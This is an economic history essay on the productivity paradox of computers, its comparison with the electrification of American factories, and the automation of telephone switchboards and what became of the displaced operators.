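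This method can't show whether computers were a good buy, because it assumes that they earn what they cost. Economists calculate multifactor productivity by subtraction, so if a company uses its computers to reorganise its work and gains far more than it paid for them, the extra gain ends up in the remainder, along with errors in the data.

A computer costs much more to own each year than its price suggests. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimate that a personal computer in 1997 lost about 30 per cent of its value over a year through depreciation and another 34 per cent because the price of computing power was falling. The owner also needed a net return of about 4 per cent to match other investments. A $2,000 computer therefore had to earn about $1,360 a year, or 68 per cent of its price, to be as good an investment as any other. Companies that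 reported very high gross returns on their computers were not necessarily earning high net returns.

Very little of that loss comes from wear. Whelan argues in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* that companies scrap working computers because keeping them running costs more than they bring in. He cites a consulting firm's estimate that in 1998 companies spent $2.30 on the wages of computer staff and consultants for every dollar they spent on hardware.

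Computers' rapid loss of value also means that much of what they produce goes to replacing them. Oliner and Sichel illustrated this in 1994 with an imaginary machine that produces $6 trillion of goods a year but wears out completely each year and costs $6 trillion to replace. It would double the size of the American economy of the time without making anyone better off.

### Too few computers to matter

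Stephen Oliner of the Federal Reserve Board and Daniel Sichel, then at the Brookings Institution, concluded in 1994 that there was no puzzle. Between 1970 and 1992 the stock of computers grew by 27.6 per cent a year, but computers accounted for an average of only 0.6 per cent of business income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of 0.16 or 0.17 of a percentage point a year, when total output grew by 2.77 per cent a year. After subtracting the cost of replacing old machines, they put the contribution at 0.06 of a point. They wrote that Solow's remark was wrong because "computers were not everywhere". In 1993 computers made up 2 per cent of the value of American business equipment and buildings, whereas railways had made up about 18 per cent in 1890.

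Oliner and Sichel then tried assumptions more favourable to computers. The economist Alan Krueger had found that people who used a computer at work earned 10 to 15 per cent more than similar people who didn't. Oliner and Sichel took the top figure and assumed that computers caused all of it. The share of workers using a computer rose from 24.6 per cent in 1984 to 37.4 per cent in 1989. A 15 per cent gain for the additional 12.8 per cent of workers comes to 1.9 per cent over five years, or 0.38 of a point a year. That is about twice their ordinary estimate, and it is surely too high, since some of the extra pay rewarded training or ability. Even so, it would have offset only a quarter of the slowdown, which they put at about one and a half points.

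Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, who discussed the paper, compared computers with the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey's company. Its value might be growing by 50 per cent a year, but nobody expected it to revive the nation's productivity, because it was too small.

When Oliner and Sichel added software, computer staff and other information equipment, the contribution to growth came to about 0.5 of a percentage point a year for 1987 to 1992. William Nordhaus of Yale remarked that this was larger than the effect of any of the usual explanations for the slowdown, such as oil prices and regulation. Labour economists were also blaming new technology, including computers, for the widening pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers, as Killingsworth might have expected. William Dickens argued that if computers were too minor to affect productivity, it was hard to see how they could have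 affected wages so much.

The calculation also leaves out part of what Solow may have meant. Jack Triplett, a former chief economist at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, thought Solow was talking about multifactor productivity. The computer term in the equation doesn't include multifactor productivity, which should have risen if computers had been a sign of faster technical change in general. Kevin Stiroh had found that industries with more computers got more output per hour simply by having more equipment, with no gain in multifactor productivity. On that evidence, companies had benefited from replacing some labour and other machinery with something cheaper, but technical change in general had not sped up.

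### Was the fault in the statistics?

Triplett reviewed seven explanations for the paradox. One was that there were few computers, and he accepted that this explained why they had added little to output growth. Under three others, the paradox resulted from problems with the statistics.

One explanation was that the government overstated how fast computers were improving, because people who had used a quarter of their old computer's capacity now used a tenth of the new one's and took just as long to type a letter. Triplett rejected this argument because buyers had paid for the extra capacity, and because the time it takes to type a letter depends mostly on the typist.

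A better argument is that most computers went to industries whose output is hard to measure. More than 70 per cent of private investment in them was in trade, finance, property and other services. A factory can count the engines it makes, but a bank's output is harder to define. With cash machines, for example, each withdrawal cost the bank about half as much as one at the counter, but customers made about twice as many for the same amount of business, so the bank saved little. The main benefit was that customers could get money on a Sunday, but most banks didn't charge for this, so it wasn't included in their measured output.

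But measurement errors could explain the slowdown only if they grew after 1973. If statisticians had missed half a point of growth every year, the true rates would have been 3.4 per cent before 1973 and 1.6 per cent after, and the drop would still have been 1.8 points. Triplett doubted that the errors had grown nearly enough, and noted that the slowdown was abrupt, whereas measurement would have worsened gradually. He guessed that mismeasurement hid some of computers' contribution but did not resolve the paradox.

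McGuckin and Stiroh (2000), in *Do Computers Make Output Harder to Measure?*, estimated how much measurement error lowered the productivity figures. They assumed that computers had raised productivity in 13 service and other non-manufacturing industries that used them heavily as much as in manufacturing, where measurement is better, and they counted any shortfall as error. By this method, worsening measurement and the growing size of these industries led statisticians to understate national productivity growth by 0.32 to 0.50 percentage points a year in the 1990s. That is a sizeable amount, but the assumption behind it is what is in dispute. If computers did less for a bank than for a car-parts maker, the method would wrongly count the difference as measurement error.

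Some benefits of computers don't show up in any industry's measured output. Triplett considered a toy company that once made its toys in the United States. Computers and cheap telecommunications let it have the toys made in Asia, ship them straight to American shops and do its billing offshore. The company becomes far more profitable, but only its head office remains in the United States, and nobody has a good way to measure a head office's output. Similarly, if new software is easier and more pleasant to use but an office worker gets no more done with it, the benefit doesn't appear in the statistics.

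### Wasted money, slow learning and bad counting

The remaining explanations put the blame on the buyers, on timing and on the people who saw a paradox.

Much of the spending on computers may have been wasted. Triplett quotes a 1998 report in the Wall Street Journal that companies abandoned 42 per cent of their information-technology projects before finishing them. The tax service had lost more than $3 billion on one failed system. Even after a successful upgrade, employees had to unlearn old commands. Companies recorded the price of the software but not this lost time, so they understated the cost of computing. Some computers did what their owners wanted without adding to the country's output. A faster trading system, for example, may help one investor beat another to a profit, but the second investor loses what the first gains.

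Triplett did not decide whether companies were wasting money on computers. He was reluctant to believe that so many would keep buying something unprofitable, but he had only anecdotal evidence either way.

Another possible explanation was that the gains came late. The economic historian Paul David had argued that factories took decades to profit from electric power and that computers might follow the same course. Triplett thought this was a poor comparison, mainly because the price of computing power had fallen so much faster than the price of electricity.

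He also suspected that people saw a paradox partly because they looked at the number of new products instead of the growth rate. Business writers were impressed by how many new products there were, but growth is a percentage, so a bigger economy needs more new products each year to keep the same pace. If 10 of an economy's 100 products are new this year, keeping up that rate takes 11 new ones next year and 26 a year a decade later. The average American grocery store stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Stores added more products in the second period than in the first, but the range only doubled, after quadrupling in the first.

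Triplett used this to argue that no one had shown that innovation was speeding up, which is a weaker claim than that it wasn't. He admitted that economic historians had not done the work that would settle the question.

### What the buyers got for their money

National averages mix companies that used computers well with those that wasted them. Erik Brynjolfsson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Lorin Hitt of the University of Pennsylvania looked at companies one by one. In earlier research of this kind, two studies of about 60 business units in the early 1980s found no gain from computers, but Brynjolfsson and Hitt's own mid-1990s work on some 350 large firms found high returns. Oliner and Sichel cited an early version of that work with a gross return of 81 per cent a year, but its margin of error, about 40 to 120 per cent, nearly included the ordinary return of 37 per cent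 that they had assumed.

Comparing companies at one moment can mislead, because well-run companies may buy more computers and also do better for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Computing Productivity*, therefore followed about 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 and compared each firm with its own past. They estimated roughly what each firm's computers were worth from a market research company's records of individual machines at about 25,000 sites. They then calculated how much each firm's output had grown beyond what its labour and ordinary capital explained, and tested whether that extra growth was larger in firms that had added more computers. They repeated the test for changes over each period from one to seven years.

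Over one year, a 1 per cent increase in computers was associated with an increase in output of about 0.01 per cent. Computers were about 1 per cent of costs, so this is what they should have added if they earned their cost. Over seven years the return was two to five times larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitt explain the difference by complementary investment. A company gets the full benefit of computers only after it has retrained people, redesigned jobs and changed how it deals with suppliers, which takes years. They describe a wholesaler that put its stock records on a computer and then reorganised the way it handled goods. It needed much less stock of each product, but it used the space to carry more products, so its total stock hardly fell and did not show the gain.

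The pattern is less clear than the summary suggests. In the simplest version of the test, the effect over three years was almost zero, and the seven-year figure is based on 488 observations and has a wide margin of error. The sample also left out most banks and insurers, which were among the heaviest users of computers. Nor could the study entirely rule out that firms bought more computers because their fast improvement gave them the money to do so. Brynjolfsson and Hitt ran several checks for this, including one that predicted each firm's computer purchases from its older equipment and outside prices, and the long-run returns generally stayed high.

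A more basic problem is that the data covered only hardware. After allowing for computers that the survey missed and for computer staff counted as ordinary labour, the long-run return fell to about $1.80 for every dollar of cost. The extra 80 cents must be either profit or the return on something nobody recorded, such as months of reorganisation. If it is the second, computers were not unusually profitable, because the gains also depended on management time and retraining, and accountants had recorded only the machines.

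Companies could earn high returns on computers while the national figures of the 1980s stayed tiny, because computers were still a small input. Some of what one company gains may also come from its rivals. But Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that some gains go to customers and are easy to miss. In their 1997 survey, computer managers at Fortune 500 companies ranked better quality and new customers above cutting costs as reasons to invest. Computers bought for those reasons would not deliver the savings in clerks that sellers had promised.

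### The revival of the late 1990s

Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 1.6 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 2.7 per cent a year from 1996 to 1999. Oliner and Sichel used the same kind of accounts as before and this time concluded that information technology was largely responsible for the speed-up. They divide it as follows.

| Source of the speed-up, 1991–95 to 1996–99 | Percentage points a year |
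|---|---|
| More computers, software and communications equipment per hour worked | 0.46 |
| Greater efficiency in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| Greater efficiency in making other chips | 0.11 |
| Greater efficiency in the rest of business | 0.32 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
| Slower improvement in the skills of the workforce | −0.13 |
| Total (the parts don't add exactly because of rounding) | 1.05 |

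The first two rows make up about two-thirds of the total. The first row reflects companies using more technology, and its size follows from the formula. In the early 1990s, computer hardware earned 1.4 per cent of business income and the stock of hardware grew by about 17 per cent a year, which gives about a quarter of a point. In the late 1990s, its share was 1.8 per cent and the stock grew by 36 per cent a year, which gives more than 0.6 of a point.

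The efficiency of computer makers was harder to observe, so Oliner and Sichel inferred it from prices. If chip prices fall steeply every year while the chipmaker's own costs don't, the company is either making many more chips with the same workers and materials or losing money. The profit margin of Intel, the largest chipmaker, rose from an average of 20 per cent in the early 1990s to 25 per cent.

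In 1994 Oliner and Sichel had projected that computer hardware would be adding only 0.13 to 0.26 of a percentage point to growth by 2003. They also calculated a "takeoff" case of 0.49, based on David's idea that large gains come only after a technology has spread widely, but doubted that the takeoff had begun. Within five years hardware was adding about 0.6. A change in how they measured the stock of hardware explains a little of the difference, but most of it came from growth in the stock, which they had assumed would be at most 24 per cent a year. Oliner and Sichel were too pessimistic after judging computers by their recent record, unlike the Upjohn economists, who had compared robots with earlier machines and still been too optimistic.

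Other economists using similar data got quite different answers. Oliner and Sichel compare the estimates below of how much computer hardware alone added to output growth.

| Estimate | Period | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whelan | 1996–98 | 0.82 |
| Oliner and Sichel | 1996–98 | 0.58 |
| Jorgenson and Stiroh | 1996–98 | 0.36 |
| Kiley | 1985–98 | −0.27 |

Most of the gap between the estimates comes from assumptions about things nobody can observe. Whelan compares an old computer to a light bulb that lasts exactly ten years. It loses roughly a tenth of its value each year but gives full light until it fails, so economists who measure capital by its resale value understate what it does. Michael Kiley, then at the Federal Reserve like Whelan, adjusted in the opposite direction, subtracting the output lost to disruption while companies install new machines. In his model, a company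 that is buying computers quickly loses more output to disruption than it gains from the machines it already has. Oliner and Sichel thought this adjustment was too large. It implied that the cost of training people and keeping systems running would drop sharply once buying slowed, but in their experience mature systems still needed a lot of support. All four estimates use much the same data on purchases, so the claim that computers added "0.6 points" is best read as the middle of a wide range.

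### Was the paradox ever resolved?

Gordon was skeptical of the revival. In 1994 he had said that computers could do little for work that involved moving heavy things or being in the same room as a customer, and that the economy was already well into diminishing returns from them. In 1999 he argued that the apparent improvement had three causes: changes in how statisticians measured prices, the usual lift to productivity from a boom, and a real improvement confined to the factories that made computers. On his first estimate, underlying productivity growth had risen by 0.3 percentage points, all of it from computer makers and none from the companies that used computers.

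Revised government figures weakened this conclusion within months. Gordon's estimate of the underlying improvement rose to about half a point, which left 0.2 points outside computer manufacturing. His account differs from Oliner and Sichel's largely because they explained the whole rise in productivity growth, while he explained what remained after removing the effect of the boom. Output per hour kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession and for a few years after, which counts against the idea that the boom had produced most of the speed-up.

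In the mid-2000s, however, productivity growth fell to roughly half its rate in the previous decade. It stayed low through most of the 2010s, while smartphones and fast internet connections reached nearly everyone. In a review of *The Second Machine Age*, a 2014 book by Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, Starr wrote that recent technology had brought no sustained gains in productivity.

Under the formula, the revival could have ended even if computers were as useful as ever, because their contribution to growth depends on how fast the stock of computers is growing. With hardware earning 1.8 per cent of income, a stock that grows by 36 per cent a year adds about 0.65 of a percentage point to growth, and one that grows by 10 per cent adds 0.18. If growth in the stock slowed from the first rate to the second, productivity growth would fall by nearly half a point, even if companies kept using every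 computer they owned and kept all the output they had gained. On this view, the late 1990s permanently raised the country's level of output but not its rate of growth.

The most direct later test looked at manufacturing, where output is easier to measure than in services. In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) examined the increasingly popular view that information technology was rapidly raising productivity and making workers redundant. People who hold this view tend to think Solow's paradox was solved long ago. If they are right, productivity should have grown faster in the American manufacturing industries that used the technology most heavily than in the others.

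There was only limited evidence for this view. On some measures, productivity grew somewhat faster in the heavy users, but not after the late 1990s. Acemoglu and colleagues were more surprised that output in the heavy users shrank relative to the rest of manufacturing, because an industry whose machines make it more efficient should be able to cut its prices and sell more. Where output per worker rose, it was because employment fell even faster than output. If an industry's output drops by 10 per cent and its workforce by 15, each remaining worker produces about 6 per cent more, so measured productivity rises.

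Computers may have displaced some of those workers, but factories also cut staff when they lose orders to foreign competitors. They may close their least efficient lines first, which raises average productivity without any new machines. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, but it is evidence against the idea that computers helped heavy users outgrow other manufacturers, because the others' output held up better.

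## Does the electrification of factories explain such delays?

In 1989 and 1990, Paul David compared computers with electric power. He thought economists were looking for the gains from computers too early, since electric power had taken about forty years to speed up productivity growth in American factories. David wrote in *Computer and Dynamo* that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos, or electric generators, were to be seen "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

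Thomas Edison's first power stations date from 1881 and 1882, and a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. The table, based on figures in Devine's history of factory power, *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), shows how slowly motors spread after that and how manufacturing productivity changed.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machinery | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
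|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by about 1.2 per cent a year in the twenty years to 1919 and by 5.6 per cent a year in the next ten. In 1929 factories made 64 per cent more than in 1919 with 5 per cent fewer hours of work.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

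In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. Belts reached the upper floors through holes in the ceilings, which also let fires spread. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them took a third to three-quarters of the engine's power.

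Factory owners first used electricity to replace the steam engine and changed nothing else. In the 1890s a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put electric motors in its basement, beside the steam engines they replaced, and ran them on current from a dam upriver. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill got cheaper power, but the weavers worked as before.

The next step was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in all. A manager could now stop one department without stopping the others, and could put a department in a side wing that was hard to reach by belt from the main engine.

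With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so parts no longer travelled back and forth across the building. Cranes could run overhead where the belts had been, and there was room for proper lighting. The roof no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter. Because power came by wire, there was less reason to stack floors around an engine, and factories increasingly spread out on a single storey.

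The engineers' own figures show why all this mattered more than the cheaper power. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel or current made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so the saving was at most 0.75 per cent of total costs. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that factories using electric drive often got 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the belts.

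### Why owners waited

In 1926 an engineer at General Electric, which sold motors, still recommended group drive for many uses, which is odd if the gains were that large. One reason was that group drive was cheaper. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so their shared motor only has to meet the group's average load, plus a margin. With unit drive, each motor must handle its own machine's heaviest cut, so the same machines needed five to seven times as much motor capacity.

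Factory owners also had to buy more than motors. Most machine tools of 1901 had pulleys for belts and no place to attach a motor, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Owners also needed a reliable supply of current. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but in 1919 they bought it for 57 per cent, as electric companies built bigger stations and cut their prices. The Detroit Edison Company even lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them free of charge, because manufacturers gained little from motors they didn't know how to use.

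The new buildings, machine tools and power supply were complementary investments, like the retraining and reorganisation that computers needed later. They were hardest to justify in an old factory. To get the full benefit of unit drive, the owner of a sound four-storey mill would have had to scrap the building and its steam engine. Many therefore waited, like the owners of old lathes, until they needed a new plant anyway.

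A technology that requires this much adjustment in so many industries is a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), by David and his fellow economic historian Gavin Wright, quotes a definition under which such a technology has much room for improvement, many kinds of users, many possible products and processes, and strong links with other inventions. Electric power fits easily, but David and Wright were uneasy about how many other technologies scholars had included, among them lasers, railways and even the factory system. They thought that history might not be long enough to contain so many separate revolutions.

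Part of David's argument is arithmetical. Suppose a redesigned factory needs 30 per cent less labour and capital for the same output, and a share *s* of the industry has been redesigned. Average cost is then 1 − 0.3*s*, so costs fall fastest when *s* is rising fastest. If *s* follows the usual S-shaped curve, slow at first, then quick, then slow again, productivity growth peaks when *s* is about 54 per cent. Motors passed half of factory power at about the end of the First World War, and productivity surged over the next ten years. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David used the comparison with electrification to explain why he had thought it too early, in 1990, to be disappointed with computers.

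### What else happened in the 1920s

Multifactor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so the cause must have affected nearly all of them. David and Wright thought that electric power, though an obvious candidate, was not enough to explain the change.

After 1920 an hour of industrial labour also cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914, but the war stopped them, and new laws in the early 1920s kept most of them from coming again. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep their workers. They had another reason to do so in electrified factories, where one careless worker could hold up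 a whole chain of machines. Many preferred high school graduates. Schools hadn't taught these graduates to run the machines, but employers took a diploma as a sign that someone could follow instructions and would turn up.

A rough calculation supports David and Wright. If every factory in the country had made Crocker's gain of 30 per cent during the 1920s, and none had made it earlier, manufacturing's multifactor productivity would have risen by 30 per cent. One estimate of the actual rise is 76 per cent. Factories designed around unit drive from the start probably gained more than those Crocker described in 1901, but other factories had made their gains before 1919, and in 1929 more than a fifth of factory power still did not come from electric motors. The change to motors alone seems to account for less than half of the rise.

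Other countries' experience supports the same conclusion. Japanese factories adopted technology that had already been developed, and by 1930 they had switched to electric power more completely than American ones. Their multifactor productivity also grew fastest in the 1920s, but its growth rate rose only from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent a year, a much smaller increase than the American one. British factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electricity by the end of the 1930s, and labour costs in Britain had risen about as fast as in the United States between 1913 and 1924. Yet multifactor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience coping with high wages and that Britain had let its apprenticeships decline without doing much to replace them. Britain had also lost export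 markets and had an overvalued currency for part of the period, so these explanations are hard to test by comparing only two countries.

*General Purpose Technologies and Economic Growth* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2010) compares electricity use in the factories of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War. The spread of electricity did not reliably bring a burst of productivity growth in these countries. The American experience of the 1920s, from which David drew his lesson, looks like an unusually good case.

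### The J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later turned the idea of a delayed payoff into an argument about measurement, which they call the productivity J-curve. When companies adopt a general-purpose technology, their employees spend a lot of time redesigning work and learning new methods. This time is an investment because it pays off for years, but statisticians mostly count the hours worked without counting the redesigned work and new skills as output.

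Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For three years, it takes five of them off production to plan a new way of working. From the fourth year, all 100 are back in production and the new methods yield three extra units a year, an annual return of 20 per cent on the 15 worker-years spent on planning.

| | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Goods produced | Measured output per worker | Goods plus the value of the redesign work |
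|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Years 1 to 3 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 0.95 | 100 |
| Year 4 onwards | 100 | 0 | 103 | 1.03 | 103 |

Measured productivity drops by 5 per cent, then jumps by more than 8 per cent in the fourth year. Plotted over time, it looks roughly like a J, with a short dip and then a longer rise. Both changes are partly illusory. In the first three years the company produces as much as before, but part of its output is a plan, which nobody records. Afterwards it makes three more units a year than it did originally because the plan is useful, but the plan isn't counted as capital, so the whole gain looks like a rise in efficiency. The company makes 15 fewer units of goods in total during the dip, and it takes until the end of the eighth year to make up the loss.

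The electrification table shows output per unit of capital falling by half between 1879 and 1919, but most of this dip must have had causes other than electrification. About three-fifths of it had happened by 1899, when motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of factory power. Electrification could explain some of the rest, because group drive added motors to factories that kept much of their old shafting, so owners were paying for two systems at once.

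The J-curve is also easy to use as an excuse. If the five planners in the example had wasted their time, the figures for the first three years would be the same, but output in the fourth year would be back at 100 instead of 103.

### Is a computer like a motor?

Triplett objected that electricity and computers had spread in opposite orders. As he saw it, electric power went first to new uses. A mill beside a stream kept its water wheel, which was cheaper to run, while electricity let other owners build where there was no stream. Motors replaced the old wheels and engines only much later. Computers first replaced mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters, which were so much more expensive that they vanished within years.

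Triplett thought this made it unwise to expect a late surge. Companies put computers to their most valuable uses first, so each further use is worth less than the one before. As a graduate student, he had taken his punched cards to the computer centre and waited for the machine, because its time was worth more than his. By 1998 the computer on his desk sat idle most of the time, which he took as a sign that much of what people now did with computers wasn't worth very much.

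Triplett attributed the difference to price, and David's reply was mostly about prices too. He cited an estimate that the price of computer services, hardware and software combined, fell by 7.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 1993. The price of electric power fell by only 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, a period about as early in its history, but then by 6.8 per cent a year over the following decade and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920. These rates are close enough for the comparison to remain plausible, but they don't fully answer Triplett, who cited a two-thousandfold fall in the price of computing power over 45 years, or about 16 per cent a year. David replied that much of the extra speed went into running bloated software, so users gained less from it than hardware prices suggested.

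David also compared how fast the two technologies spread. The share of factory power that came from motors driving machines directly or in groups grew by 26.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914. Computers' share of the services that companies got from their equipment grew by 26.4 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997. But David had estimates only up to 1992 and extended them to 1997 himself. From 1979 to 1992 the share rose from 0.56 to 18.4 per cent, or about 31 per cent a year, so the match is weaker than it looks. He warned readers that such resemblances were probably coincidences.

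David's better answer is that replacing equipment quickly doesn't mean the work changes. The Taftville mill replaced its steam engines quickly and went on weaving in the same way. David thought many offices had done something similar in the 1980s, when they bought personal computers and used a small part of the machines' power to imitate the simple terminals of their companies' old mainframes. Clerks produced better-looking reports, but the flow of work stayed the same. Triplett's history of electricity is also too simple, since Taftville and other early users put motors into existing factories.

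Triplett could still be right about the size of the remaining gains. Factories improved once their owners scrapped the line shafts, but nobody knew in 1998 how much offices would gain from being reorganised.

### What would prove it wrong?

David never gave a date for the surge. He wrote that the analogy did not show that one must come, or how fast computers would spread. That was sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any disappointing decade can count as part of the wait. The surge in factories came about forty years after Edison's first stations, but applying that delay to computers doesn't help much, because the result depends on the starting point. Counting forty years from the first commercial computers, in the early 1950s, gives the revival of the 1990s, while counting from the microprocessor, which David used as the starting point when he compared prices, gives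 about 2011, when productivity was growing slowly.

The comparison is also subject to selection bias. People compare computers with electricity because electricity eventually succeeded. Many other inventions started slowly and then failed, and their early years get little attention.

A better test compares users at the same moment instead of waiting for the national figures. If the gains are late because reorganising takes time, even users with every advantage should see little for years and then pull ahead. If they are late because the technology is still too expensive for most people, the few who can get it cheaply should gain right away. If the technology has little benefit, users with cheap access and new buildings should still have gained nothing after ten or twenty years, and there should be no trace of the hidden investment.

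Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, ran a test of this kind on American factories from 1890 to 1940. Electricity was at first expensive to send over long distances, so factories within about 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric station had a large advantage, especially in industries that used a lot of power. Fiszbein and colleagues therefore measured whether the gap in output per worker between these industries and others widened more in counties near a station than in those farther away. This comparison removes the effect of an industry growing quickly everywhere, or of a town prospering for reasons unrelated to hydroelectric power.

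The gap was already widening by 1900, and by 1920 being near a power station had added about 10 per cent to the productivity growth of an industry that used a lot of power, relative to one that used little. Factories near the stations had also changed their equipment and mix of workers within ten years. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally, ignoring location, the long delay that David described reappeared. On this evidence, most factories waited because cheap current had not reached them, and those that had it reorganised fairly quickly.

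The finding weakens David's account but does not refute it. David was mainly concerned with multifactor productivity, and, as with computers, more machinery can raise output per worker without raising multifactor productivity. The data are also totals for each industry in each city, because the census's records of individual factories no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) instead uses North Carolina's own reports on its factories from 1905 to 1926, but these cover only one state.

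For computers, the evidence from the same kind of comparison is mixed. The companies Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied gained more over seven years than over one, as the theory requires. But the manufacturing industries that used computers most heavily had no advantage in productivity growth after the late 1990s, when many of them had already been using computers for twenty years or more. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson look for the hidden investment in share prices, reasoning that investors will pay more for a company that has reorganised well. That at least makes the theory testable, but investors also pay more for a company that has little competition, and they sometimes pay too much.

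## When machines did take over a task, what happened to the people who had done it?

When Benjamin Fairless of U.S. Steel dismissed the fear of automation in 1955, his main example was the 79 per cent rise in telephone operators during the 1940s, from about 201,000 to about 360,000. Today, according to Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators the Elimination of a Job* (2024), there are "nearly zero".

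The decade Fairless cited favoured his argument. By 1940 about 60 per cent of the telephones in AT&T's network, which covered most of the country, already had dials. During the Second World War the government restricted the use of copper, and AT&T almost stopped installing automatic exchanges, so they hardly spread during part of that decade.

His figure also covers only the number of jobs in one occupation. It doesn't show what happened to the operators whose exchanges were automated, or whether total employment in the country rose or fell. An occupation can grow while companies dismiss some of the people in it, and it can disappear without raising unemployment.

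### Telephone operators, city by city

In 1920, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. A caller gave the operator a number, and she plugged a wire into the right socket. In big cities she often passed the call to a second operator, who might complete 800 to 1,000 calls an hour at busy times. About 4 per cent of young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators at any one time. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so perhaps one in seven such women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

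Each turn of a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until they connected the two lines. Preparing an exchange for dial service took two or three years, but the changeover, which telephone companies called a cutover, took a few minutes.

The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), used the dates of these cutovers to measure how automation affects a local labour market. They searched AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates. They concentrated on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually changed at once. Of these, 261 had changed by 1940. Using census records from 1910 to 1940, they compared the changes that followed a cutover with changes over the same years in cities that still had operators.

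The comparison is fair only if the cities that switched to dialling were not already changing differently from the others. Bigger cities tended to switch first, so Feigenbaum and Gross allowed for size, and they found no sign that young women's employment had been following a different trend beforehand. Some of the timing looks almost accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

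After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent, immediately and permanently. The lost jobs had made up nearly 2 per cent of all jobs held there by young, white, American-born women, but the proportion of these women who had work did not fall. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators dropped by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Women in their early twenties tended to get the office jobs, which paid about the same as operating a switchboard. Teenagers were more likely to become waitresses, who earned less.

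The estimate for total employment is less precise than the summary suggests. Operators' jobs had employed 0.66 per cent of all young women in these cities, working or not. Measured employment rose by 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points in either direction. That rules out a fall in employment several times larger than the loss of the switchboard jobs. It can't quite rule out that most of those jobs went unreplaced, although the growth of secretarial and restaurant work makes that unlikely.

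Feigenbaum and Gross found that much of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had never employed a secretary before. They think employers found new uses for a supply of suitable young women, partly because they ruled out other explanations. Fairless had argued that machines make things cheaper, so people buy more and employers hire more. That did not happen here, because telephone companies usually raised their charges after a cutover, using the cost of the equipment to justify the increase to regulators. Dialling also saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

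The replacement work did not appear everywhere. In cities that the early years of the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after a cutover. New jobs were also slower to appear in manufacturing cities, where most employers hired men. Both findings support Reuther's argument more than Fairless's, because in both cases the outcome depended on how much everyone else was spending and hiring.

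### The women who already had the job

Women who were working as operators when their city automated its telephone exchanges did worse than the girls who never got the chance to become operators. Most women changed their surname when they married, so historians usually lose track of them between one census and the next. Feigenbaum and Gross traced operators through FamilySearch, a website where people build family trees and attach old records to their relatives. They could find only about one operator in six, so they weighted the results to make the group resemble operators as a whole. They then compared each operator with women of similar age and background who lived in the same neighbourhood and had other jobs.

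Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that automated were 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone operators than women in cities that had not, a reduction of about a third. Few of the displaced operators moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to the private switchboards of hotels and large companies. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have a job. Among women of all ages who were still working, former operators in automated cities were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than the occupations of former operators elsewhere.

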